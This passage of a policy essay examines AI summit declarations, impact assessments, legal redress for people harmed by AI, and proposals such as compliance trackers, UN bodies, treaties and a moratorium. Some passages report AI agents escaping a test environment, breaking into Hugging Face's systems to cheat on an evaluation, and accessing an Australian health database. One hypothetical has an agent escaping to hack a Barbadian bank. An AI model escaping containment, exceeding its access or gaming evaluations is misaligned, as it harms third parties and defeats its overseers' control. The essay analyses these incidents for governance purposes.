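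That could save a small council from writing the same description twice, but EDRi worries that it could become a shortcut. A police force might carefully explain how long it stores images and who can see them, then say almost nothing about wrongful arrests. EDRi also thinks the amendment weakens or complicates oversight by the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which are among the few outsiders that can demand the documents.

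### Do technical tests push rights aside?

*India AI Summit* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, criticises the New Delhi meeting for discussing "responsible AI" only in general terms and never reaching concrete obligations on due diligence, impact assessment or remedy. The declaration contains no such obligations. IHRB also says that more than 500 sessions gave little or no attention to bias in welfare systems, working conditions in data supply chains, or the effects of data centres on health and the environment, but it does not explain how it reviewed so many sessions.

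IHRB wants companies to extend their due diligence to the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, often for low pay through subcontractors in poorer countries. Testing the finished model would not reveal how a contractor treated these workers, and an impact assessment might miss them too. HUDERIA's list of risk factors covers the rights of people who operate a system, but mentions labellers only as a possible source of bias. IHRB also welcomed new guidance on responsible AI that the OECD issued during the summit.

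*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues more broadly that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of a model, even though people choose which risks to name and measure. Once experts define the problem as technical, they look for technical solutions, and responsibility goes to the developers and specialists who test models. Questions about who was harmed, who should answer for it and how to put it right get less attention.

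They illustrate this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but found that several human decisions about design and configuration had contributed. OpenAI later acknowledged that a team had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

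The example supports their point about responsibility, because calling an agent "rogue" makes it easier to forget that people set up the test and that a team had seen a warning sign. The example is weaker evidence that technical work displaces work on rights. Hugging Face needed to know how the agent got in, and a study of affected groups would not have shown that. Governments can also address both technical risks and rights, as the Bletchley endorsers did when they wrote about privacy and bias alongside catastrophic misuse.

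Still, the summit record fits the argument fairly well. By November 2026, governments had a network of institutes for testing models and planned to publish the results in a standard format. They had not agreed on anything similar for assessing effects on people's rights, although any government could use HUDERIA.

*A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, warns that risk management is becoming a set of technocratic practices. It argues that these practices suit large technology companies and their experts but do not reduce harm enough. It recommends looking beyond the AI model to data sets, organisations and professional training. The warning could also apply to impact assessments if companies hire consultants to fill in the forms.

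### Do impact assessments work?

An impact assessment can be completed without properly examining the risks, as a British court case shows. South Wales Police had completed a data protection impact assessment before using live facial recognition in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, a local resident, challenged the force, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing the right to privacy. The court also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

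The case can be cited both for and against requiring impact assessments. The force had written an assessment and used the cameras anyway. But because the law required the assessment, a judge could examine it and find it inadequate, which no court could have done with a promise in a summit declaration. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software for bias, and that evaluation supplied the facts that the assessment should have contained.

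Under a related duty in New York City, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software is covered. A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, but the result suggests that a duty to assess achieves little if an organisation can decide for itself that the duty does not apply.

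A company that completed every part of HUDERIA honestly would still struggle with some catastrophic risks. If a model might help someone release a new pathogen, for example, everyone could be affected, nobody has good data on the probability, and the deaths could not be reversed. Someone planning such an attack would not carry out an assessment. The disaster would fall within HUDERIA's scope because the right to life is a human right, but the developer would learn more from having biologists test the model.

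There is good reason to evaluate frontier models, but it doesn't justify leaving impact assessments out of the declarations, because different organisations can do the two jobs. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, while a welfare office that uses a high-risk system must assess the system's effects on claimants. Neither needs the other's expertise, such as the developer's knowledge of biology or the office's knowledge of its claimants.

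## Can a person harmed by an AI system obtain redress?

A person harmed by an AI system can sometimes obtain redress, but only through national or European law. No summit declaration provides a way to file a complaint. The national and European laws have serious gaps, especially when people don't know that software affected a decision or when the company responsible is in another country.

### What redress requires

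A mother whose benefits stop needs to know that software flagged her claim, and roughly why, before she can dispute the decision. She needs a complaints process that she can afford and understand. Someone independent of the benefits agency has to decide the case, with the power to overrule the agency. Finally, someone has to repair the harm.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes preventive remedies from compensatory ones in its guide to the right to an effective remedy. The mother needs both, because restoring her benefits next month won't repay what she borrowed for this month's rent. She may also want the agency to correct the software, which would help claimants who never complained.

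If any of these elements is missing, the others may be useless. An excellent appeal court can't help a woman who never appeals because she assumes an official read her file and found a real problem.

Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and needs to do more for people who have already been harmed. The same is true of the summit declarations, even those that describe the dangers of AI in most detail.

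### What the declarations offer

At Bletchley, governments listed transparency, explainability and accountability among the matters that needed attention. All three could help a person challenge a decision, but no government promised to provide them.

The Seoul ministers went slightly further by encouraging everyone who develops or deploys AI to try to prevent, reduce and remedy adverse impacts. This is the closest any text from the four summits comes to redress, but it leaves the remedy to whoever caused the harm. A company could follow the advice by fixing its software without paying anyone or answering complaints. In Paris in 2025, governments only listed consumer protection among the questions for "global reflection".

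The words "remedy", "redress", "complaint", "liability", "compensation", "accountability" and "transparency" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, which NewsX (2026) reproduced in full, or in the draft of 10 February from the Council of the European Union.

In the Paris Call of November 2026, as given in the text from the Government of the Netherlands, signatories affirm the principle that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. Policy makers also recognise the need for laws that "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", including "where harm crosses borders".

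Clearer liability law could eventually help victims of a major accident, but a clear law can still leave them without compensation. A statute that freed developers from all liability for what their models do, for example, would be clear and would give companies the "legal certainty" that the signatories also want. The signatories did not say that victims should receive compensation, or that anyone should tell people when AI has affected them.

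### A family loses its benefits

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) says that in 2024 the organisation documented an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from several government databases to help judge who is eligible.

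Suppose an AI system confuses a father in Hyderabad with a car owner of the same name. It flags the family as having hidden its wealth, and the state cancels their food ration.

#### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the summit and endorsed the declaration, but the declaration names no office the family could approach, and no court would order the state to restore the ration because of it. Its endorsers hoped AI would help people get access to services and did not consider that it might also cause people to lose them.

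The family would have to use Indian law. This can work, since in 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck ration cards it had cancelled. But a family that can't afford food is unlikely to bring such a case itself, and usually has to rely on activists or lawyers to do so.

#### The Covenant on civil and political rights

Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India has ratified, requires a state to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose Covenant rights it violates. A competent authority must decide the claim, and the state must enforce the decision.

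However, the family must first show that a right in this Covenant was violated. The right to social security is in the separate covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which has no equivalent article on remedies.

The family's best argument may be discrimination. In 1987 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the Netherlands had discriminated against a married woman by requiring her to prove that she was her family's breadwinner to get unemployment benefit, when married men did not have to. The same reasoning could apply if Telangana's software wrongly flagged families from a religious minority much more often than others. If its mistakes were random, the family would have a weaker case, but they might still argue that the state had misused their personal data or denied them a fair hearing.

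The family would go to Indian courts first. It could not then complain to the Committee, because India has not accepted individual complaints. Where a country has accepted them, the Committee can call for compensation and a change in the law, but the government may ignore it.

#### The Framework Convention

India can't join the Framework Convention yet, so suppose that the same thing happens to a family in Norway once the Convention is in force and Norway has ratified it.

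Article 14 would give this family more than the Covenant does. The text published by the Council of Europe requires states to ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI. States must also document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give that documentation to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected.

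The information must be enough for the family to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The second phrase matters because benefits agencies often have an official approve what the software recommends. Where appropriate, the family must also be able to contest the use of the system itself. The family could then argue that the agency should stop matching people by name, which would also protect other families.

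Article 14 also requires an effective way to complain to "competent authorities", but does not require that these be courts or have the power to order compensation. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights.

The Convention has several weaknesses that matter in this case:

- States must provide remedies only "to the extent" that their other international obligations require them, and in a way that fits their own legal systems. A family whose loss is not a human rights violation may gain nothing.
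- The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI covers those who interact with a system, such as users of a chatbot. The family never interacts with the fraud software, so it depends on the vaguer duty to provide information "where appropriate".
- The Convention defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs. An agency could argue that a simple program following fixed rules is not AI, even if it makes exactly the same mistake.

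If Norway ignored the Convention, the family could bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights only under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

#### European Union law

The family would have the most options in an EU country, mostly under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts software from making decisions alone when they seriously affect a person. National law may allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. People can ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision works.

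An agency might try to avoid these rules by having an official approve every flag. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that says these are trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh that claim against the person's rights.

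The AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits.

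| Whom the family approaches | What it can obtain | Where the route can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits agency, then a court or tribunal under national law | Restored benefits, with arrears | The judge may accept the agency's account of what the software found |
| The benefits agency, under the GDPR | Its data, an explanation, and the safeguards that national law provides | The state may restrict these rights to protect aims such as social security, so the agency may keep its fraud checks secret |
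| The data protection authority | Corrected data, an order to stop the processing, or a fine on the agency | The authority can't award compensation |
| A court, under the GDPR | Compensation for financial loss or distress | The family must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused its loss |
| The market surveillance authority, under the AI Act | An investigation of the system | The authority doesn't have to settle the family's own case |
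| The benefits agency, under the AI Act | An explanation of the system's role | The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, so the family probably can't use this right yet |

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly these routes to redress can fail. Over several years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, or demanded large repayments over small mistakes. Its software scored applications for risk and used nationality as one factor. The Netherlands had courts, appeals and a data protection authority throughout, but until 2019 its highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law.

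In December 2020 the government offered each wronged family at least €30,000. A year later the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but none of that money went to the parents. Journalists, members of parliament and a few persistent lawyers did much to bring about the compensation. New rights to an explanation might have shortened the scandal by letting parents and judges question the risk scores earlier, but would not have changed the strict repayment rules.

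### A foreign AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados

At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, a case that is so far hypothetical. *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds* (Joseph, 2026) reported earlier that month that financial regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI poses a systemic risk to the island's financial system, though they still wanted closer monitoring of how the sector uses the technology.

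Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet, breaks into a bank in Bridgetown, copies customers' records and disrupts payments for a week. The bank has never bought anything from the laboratory.

Human rights treaties would help the bank very little, because the Covenant protects individuals, not companies. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the Framework Convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The bank's customers could argue that the hack violated their privacy, but it is disputed whether the United States owes any Covenant duties to people abroad.

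The bank would therefore have to sue. If it sued in Barbados, it would have to convince the court of its jurisdiction over a foreign company and, if it won, ask an American court to enforce the judgment. This route is slow but could work, because California's courts generally enforce foreign money judgments if the original court was fair and had jurisdiction.

The bank could also sue in California, where it could demand the laboratory's records before trial. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system in California cannot defend itself there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the bank would normally have to prove that the laboratory was careless, and courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The customers might find it easier to sue the bank for failing to protect their data, and the bank could then have to compensate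 them even though it was also a victim of the hack.

Mottley's answer leaves open whether the laboratory should pay only if it was careless. Under strict liability, the bank would have to prove only that the agent caused its loss. This would make sense for dangerous tests, since the laboratory chooses the safeguards and can buy insurance, while a bank on the other side of the Caribbean can do neither. But it would make even a careful laboratory pay for an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

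The British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body, prefers liability based on fault. But it recommends that courts be able to presume fault in some circumstances when an AI system is so hard to explain that the victim can't realistically prove it. This would help victims without making developers liable for every accident.

Mottley wanted a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, allAfrica reported. It would not help here, because the laboratory sold nothing to the bank, and cutting off Barbadian customers would not stop an agent on a Californian server from attacking over the internet.

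The American government would be better placed to stop the agent. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported in July that US lawmakers wanted their government to be able to order a quick shutdown of AI tools that threaten the public. Such a power could protect Barbados too, but officials in Washington would decide when to use it, and it would not compensate the bank.

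The Paris Call is the most relevant declaration here because it covers harm across borders. But the United States has not signed it, and the signatories did not define "large-scale damages". The definition matters because a loss that would be minor for a leading AI laboratory could ruin a bank in a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

### Why people in Britain can't get redress

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has published the most detailed recent account of the problem in a single country. Its September 2026 report is based on ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It covers AI that singles out workers for discipline without good reason and AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

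The committee found that people often don't know that AI has affected them. Those who do may be unable to show why a system produced its result, because even the organisation using it may not know. Liability is also uncertain, since large developers can use contracts to pass it to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. These organisations may be less able to find faults or prevent harm.

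If a local council buys fraud detection software under such a contract, a claimant who loses a payment can challenge the council. But the council can't inspect how the software works, and the developer has little financial reason to correct it. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the British benefits system already uses AI to detect fraud.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English private law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the group relied on established rules such as those on contract, negligence, product liability and defamation.

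Both conclusions can be right. The taskforce asked whether a court could decide who is liable, while the committee also asked whether a harmed person would ever reach court. A benefit claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her has no reason to see a lawyer. The taskforce also considered only private law, so its conclusion has little bearing on challenges to government decisions, which cause much of the harm to benefit claimants.

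The committee's main recommendations on redress would address each of these obstacles. Anyone using a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose that they are using it and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", as Rijo reports. Every company in the supply chain would have duties suited to its role, so a developer could no longer leave all the responsibility to the council.

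In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), the committee also calls for one independent body to receive concerns about AI, monitor harm and punish wrongdoing. It wants stronger rules on automated decisions and warns that a "human in the loop" is not enough. For example, an official with two minutes to check each flag will probably approve nearly all of them.

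A single body would spare people from working out which regulator to approach. But according to the committee's summary, the body could impose sanctions but not award compensation. A claimant might still need to go to a court or tribunal to get her money back, and need legal help to do so.

### Could a declaration provide for redress?

After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty International called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) also reports that Amnesty argued voluntary pledges and industry standards can't replace enforceable rules that prevent violations and ensure access to remedy. A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not properly taken up grassroots organisations' proposals, which included transparency obligations and independent oversight.

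Amnesty is right that a voluntary pledge can't secure a remedy. The family in Hyderabad needs an authority that can order the state to restore its ration, and a company's promise to use AI responsibly does not create one.

The summits have had some influence, since legislators later turned some of the companies' Seoul promises into law. The British committee is as critical of voluntary arrangements as Amnesty is, but it still wants Britain to play a leading role at the summits and seek to join international declarations on AI safety.

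A government could argue that redress belongs to national law, so it is unfair to blame a declaration for not providing it. This is partly right, because a declaration can't hear evidence or order a payment, and countries have very different courts and welfare systems. It would be very difficult to write a detailed procedure in two pages that suited both Norway and India.

Governments can still use a declaration to promise redress at home. In the Paris Call, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which each government will have to set up under its own law. They could also have promised a channel for people harmed by AI.

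The New Delhi endorsers could also have agreed to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision to stop their benefits, and to let an independent official review the decision. An existing ombudsman or tribunal could do the review. Courts could not enforce such a promise, and some governments would no doubt ignore it. But campaigners in Telangana could ask why the state had not done what India had promised at its own summit.

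The bank's case shows more clearly why national law is not enough. Even with an excellent liability law, Barbados might be unable to obtain the test records of a laboratory in California. Governments could promise in a declaration to make their developers preserve evidence after a cross-border incident, to name an office for foreign victims to contact, and to help courts obtain the records. The Paris signatories recognised that harm from AI crosses borders, but did not promise any of these measures.

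## Would follow-up procedures or a treaty work better?

Governments could promise in a single sentence to help foreign victims of AI accidents, but somebody would then have to check whether they did. Some critics of the summits want regular reports on the promises governments have already made, while others want a UN framework, a treaty or a halt to frontier development. Nobody has tested most of these ideas on AI, but governments have made voluntary commitments at other summits for decades, and researchers have measured how often those commitments are kept.

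### The case for declarations

States can agree on a declaration faster than they can bring a treaty into force. India had a nearly finished declaration on 10 February 2026, and 90 states had endorsed it within weeks. The Framework Convention, a treaty, opened for signature in September 2024 and had one ratification two years later. Leading AI models change every few months, so a treaty on them may be out of date before it takes effect.

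A declaration can also include countries that would never accept its commitments as legal duties. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts. A strict treaty among 20 cautious states that build no frontier models might reduce the danger less than a modest understanding that both countries kept.

The strongest argument for declarations may be that they give later lawmakers ideas to borrow. In Seoul, companies accepted the idea of safety frameworks and risk thresholds, which Europe and California then used in binding rules. Developers had a harder time calling these rules unworkable because they had already agreed to something similar.

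Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), points out that earlier summits were not meant to produce binding standards either. Their hosts wanted practical results, such as Britain's safety institute and the money pledged in Paris. On this view, a vague declaration does little harm if the summit also produces something useful.

### The case against them

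A government gets credit as soon as it endorses a declaration and rarely has to account for it afterwards. Komaitis writes that a declaration "is only as good as its follow-through". He found no concrete mechanism in the New Delhi text for dealing with known harms such as biased systems or the misuse of surveillance.

Declarations may also take the place of regulation, because a minister who doesn't want a law can point to a summit instead. Civil society groups made a similar complaint about voluntary commitments in a joint statement of 29 September 2026, writing that companies speed up again after every warning while governments are still only talking about rules (full text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026). The voluntary accord that six large developers signed with the White House that month has no formal enforcement mechanism,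 according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

The evidence that voluntary texts delay laws is mixed. The EU and three American states adopted binding rules after Seoul, and the EU gave other reasons for postponing part of its AI Act. The US federal government fits the critics' argument better. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. But the voluntary accord did not replace a strict law if the federal government was never going to pass one.

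The third objection is that a text loses content as more states join. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* credits the New Delhi declaration with a more representative group of endorsers, but calls its governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". This is common but not inevitable, since the whole UN General Assembly accepted much stronger wording on human rights in 2024.

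### How often do G7 and G20 governments keep their word?

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, and the G20 adds large economies such as China, India and Brazil. Neither can legally enforce what its leaders promise at summits. Since 1996 a research group at the University of Toronto has published annual reports on whether G7 members kept their promises.

The researchers choose priority commitments from each summit and look for public evidence of what each member did. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. They convert the average into a percentage, so a government that only partly keeps every promise scores 50%.

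van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. The average was 80%, but partial efforts raise that figure. Their individual scores show full compliance in 106 of 160 cases, or 66%. The United States scored 73%, level with France and ahead of Japan, so even a government that rejects global governance keeps many of its summit promises.

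Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, used a much larger set of nearly 6,000 G7 and 8,000 G20 assessments. They found that members had fully met 62% of G7 and 54% of G20 commitments.

The record on AI is probably worse than it looks. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92% and concludes that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". But that average covers only four of the 57 AI commitments made from 2018 to 2024. One that scored 100% was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which would have been hard to break. Scott, in *G7 France*, reports a lower average of 74% across a larger set of 22 commitments on digital subjects.

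Kirton also shows that the G7's interests changed in much the same way as the AI summits' did. He counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks, but only 8 of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI.

### What makes governments more likely to comply?

Rapson and Kirton compared commitments that members kept with those they did not. The table gives their main results, with a dash where they report no figure.

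| Feature | Effect on G7 compliance | Effect on G20 compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers meet before the summit | +30% | +55% |
| Officials have a body on the same subject | +22% | – |
| Stronger, more binding wording | – | +37% |
| Commitment mentions democracy or human rights | +105% | – |
| Commitment mentions a date | – | −40% |
| Commitment mentions money | – | −55% |

These figures make sense only as changes in the odds, since a promise that members keep 62% of the time can't become 105% more likely to be kept. Read that way, a reference to democracy or human rights raises the chance of compliance from 62% to about 77%. More binding wording in the G20 raises it from 54% to about 62%.

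*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* concludes that ministerial meetings and binding wording are the most likely actual causes of higher compliance. A meeting gives officials a reason to finish work before their minister has to discuss it. *G7 France* reports that compliance with climate commitments was 10% higher in years when environment ministers met.

The result on human rights gives no support to the idea that a text mentioning human rights is harder to carry out. It also doesn't prove that adding the words makes governments behave better, since leaders may use them mostly for aims they already share.

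The result on dates is more surprising, because critics of the AI summits want more deadlines. The likely explanation is that a date makes failure easier to see. At Kananaskis, every G7 member got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity", while a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 31%. The roadmap was still the more useful promise, because anyone could check whether it existed. A high compliance score can therefore mean that governments promised very little.

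Other evidence suggests better drafting has a modest effect. Kulik, in *G7 France*, found that compliance with commitments on gender averaged 76% when they included text on how to carry them out and 73% when they did not. Rapson and Kirton's models explain only about 7% of the variation in G7 compliance and 8% in the G20, even with economic conditions included.

The most promising lesson for the AI summits is to have technology ministers meet between summits, with a small permanent staff to prepare the meetings. Outsiders can also start scoring compliance without permission, as the Toronto group did with volunteers, but the scale would be a problem. The group's Kananaskis report runs to 671 pages for 160 scores, and assessing ten promises by 90 states would require 900 scores. The endorsers of the New Delhi text also have less in common than G7 members, so their compliance would probably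 be closer to the G20's, or worse.

### Company reports and peer review

The G7 has also tried asking companies to report. It issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

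The common format lets a reader compare two companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with the safety frameworks from Seoul. But companies describe their own conduct, and those that don't take part face no penalty. Scott wants G7 leaders to require compatible reporting on high-risk AI. She is a senior lawyer at Cisco, a technology company that would benefit from one set of rules instead of several.

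The Hiroshima framework could still save future summit hosts some work. In a 2026 brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish describe how AI companies promised in New Delhi to share findings on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

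Governments review one another's human rights records at the UN Human Rights Council. Roughly every five years, each UN member state submits a report, and the UN's human rights office adds the findings of UN bodies and a summary of civil society submissions. Other governments then question the state for three and a half hours and make recommendations, and the state says which ones it accepts. The next review begins with what the state has done about the recommendations.

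In 2014 UPR Info, a non-profit in Geneva, estimated that about halfway to their next review, governments had acted at least partly on 48% of the recommendations they received. That figure isn't comparable with the G7 scores, because the recommendations come from other governments and some are very easy to follow. Friendly states also use their speaking time at reviews to praise each other. A state can also skip its own review, as the United States did in November 2025.

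Even so, the AI summits have no occasion when a government has to answer its critics' evidence in public, and this procedure would give them one. Part of it needs no new institution, because another state could use India's next review to recommend an independent check of the welfare software in Telangana.

### A public tracker

The Swiss hosts of the 2027 Geneva summit could ask each government for a page on what it has done about a few named promises, and let an independent group publish and score the replies. Narayanan and Danish want governments to review the earlier summits and their implementation before they meet in Geneva. Komaitis wants the UN to develop measurable indicators.

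The G20 offers a precedent. In December 2025 South Africa's presidency published a review of G20 summits from 2008 to 2024, which repeatedly acknowledged that performance had recently declined, according to the G20 Research Group.

Few people publicly oppose a tracker, but governments can easily ignore one. It would also have the same weaknesses as the declarations it tracks. The New Delhi declaration contains no promise on human rights or frontier risk, so its endorsers could get excellent scores without acting on either. A useful tracker would have to include the earlier commitments from Bletchley and Seoul.

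### The UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, allAfrica reported. No AI summit has come close to including as many of the countries that usually receive rules written by others.

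The Dialogue can't bind anyone. Its co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador for the first session, write a summary instead of negotiating a text. The three legal scholars writing at EJIL: Talk! found that participants said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. They produced their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presents evidence of human rights violations, greater harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions.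 Hickok and colleagues had campaigned for such a panel, so they are not neutral about it.

The Panel has also studied AI agents that escape from tests, so it covers human rights and frontier risk together, which the summits have mostly stopped doing. Its findings could help legislators in small countries who can't afford their own experts.

The United States is the main opponent of a stronger UN role. In September 2026 its delegate Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China took the opposite position at the same meeting.

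The UN bodies at least have follow-up scheduled. The Dialogue meets again in May 2027, and the General Assembly plans to review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to both bodies, at its session starting later that year.

### Guterres's framework

In Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Governments could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

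Human rights are not on the list. Yang (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* that they were one of four priorities when Guterres opened the Dialogue in July, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Testing and transparency could still help protect rights if governments apply them to welfare and police systems. But the list refers specifically to advanced models, and much of the software that wrongly stops people's benefits is not advanced.

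The one-year deadline is ambitious, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to enforce it. His successor would have to find states willing to draft the framework, probably over American objections. If the drafters wanted every country to agree, the framework could be as mild as the New Delhi text.

### An international institution

The signatories of the Call for Control want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more specific proposal on 13 October 2026. They want an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyber-attacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. The registry should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep such models off external networks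 and accept independent oversight.

*AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies have asked for an even stronger system, an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but engineering failures are a good reason for safety standards, as they are in aviation. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the AI Act enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI, although the Commission's president had joined the Call for Control less than three weeks earlier. But the Act can't protect Barbados from an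 agent that a developer tests only in California.

Containing AI systems can protect both computers and people's rights. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, which could be a privacy problem as well as a security breach. But an institution that studied only dangerous models would not help a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

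Inspection is the hardest part. Until 11 October the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. If the United States could block a close ally, an international inspector would have no access to most leading models without American consent. A narrower agreement may be easier, since the United States and China have already made a limited deal on AI incidents.

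### Wider ratification of the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's treaty offers more for human rights than any other option with an agreed text. It would oblige states to provide remedies and assess risks, although it leaves them a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies. It would do less about frontier models, because it has no thresholds or international inspectors.

The Convention is still not in force because most signatories have not ratified it, though governments rarely argue against it. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but ratification would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which is very unlikely under a president who opposes robust regulation.

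Some leaders would prefer a treaty open to every country from the start. In September 2026 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Türkiye belongs to the Council of Europe but has not ratified its existing AI treaty. A UN convention would be fairer to countries that had no part in writing the European one, but it would take years to negotiate and might well be weaker.

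### A moratorium

The civil society statement of 29 September calls for governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and begin negotiating a binding agreement. More than 60 organisations and experts support it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The moratorium would end only when five conditions were met:

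- Independent assessors certify models before release, against international standards on safety and human rights.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives.
- Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement.
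- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

In theory, this proposal would do more than any other here to protect human rights and reduce frontier risk. The third condition could cover the badly paid workers who label data, as well as people harmed by a finished system.

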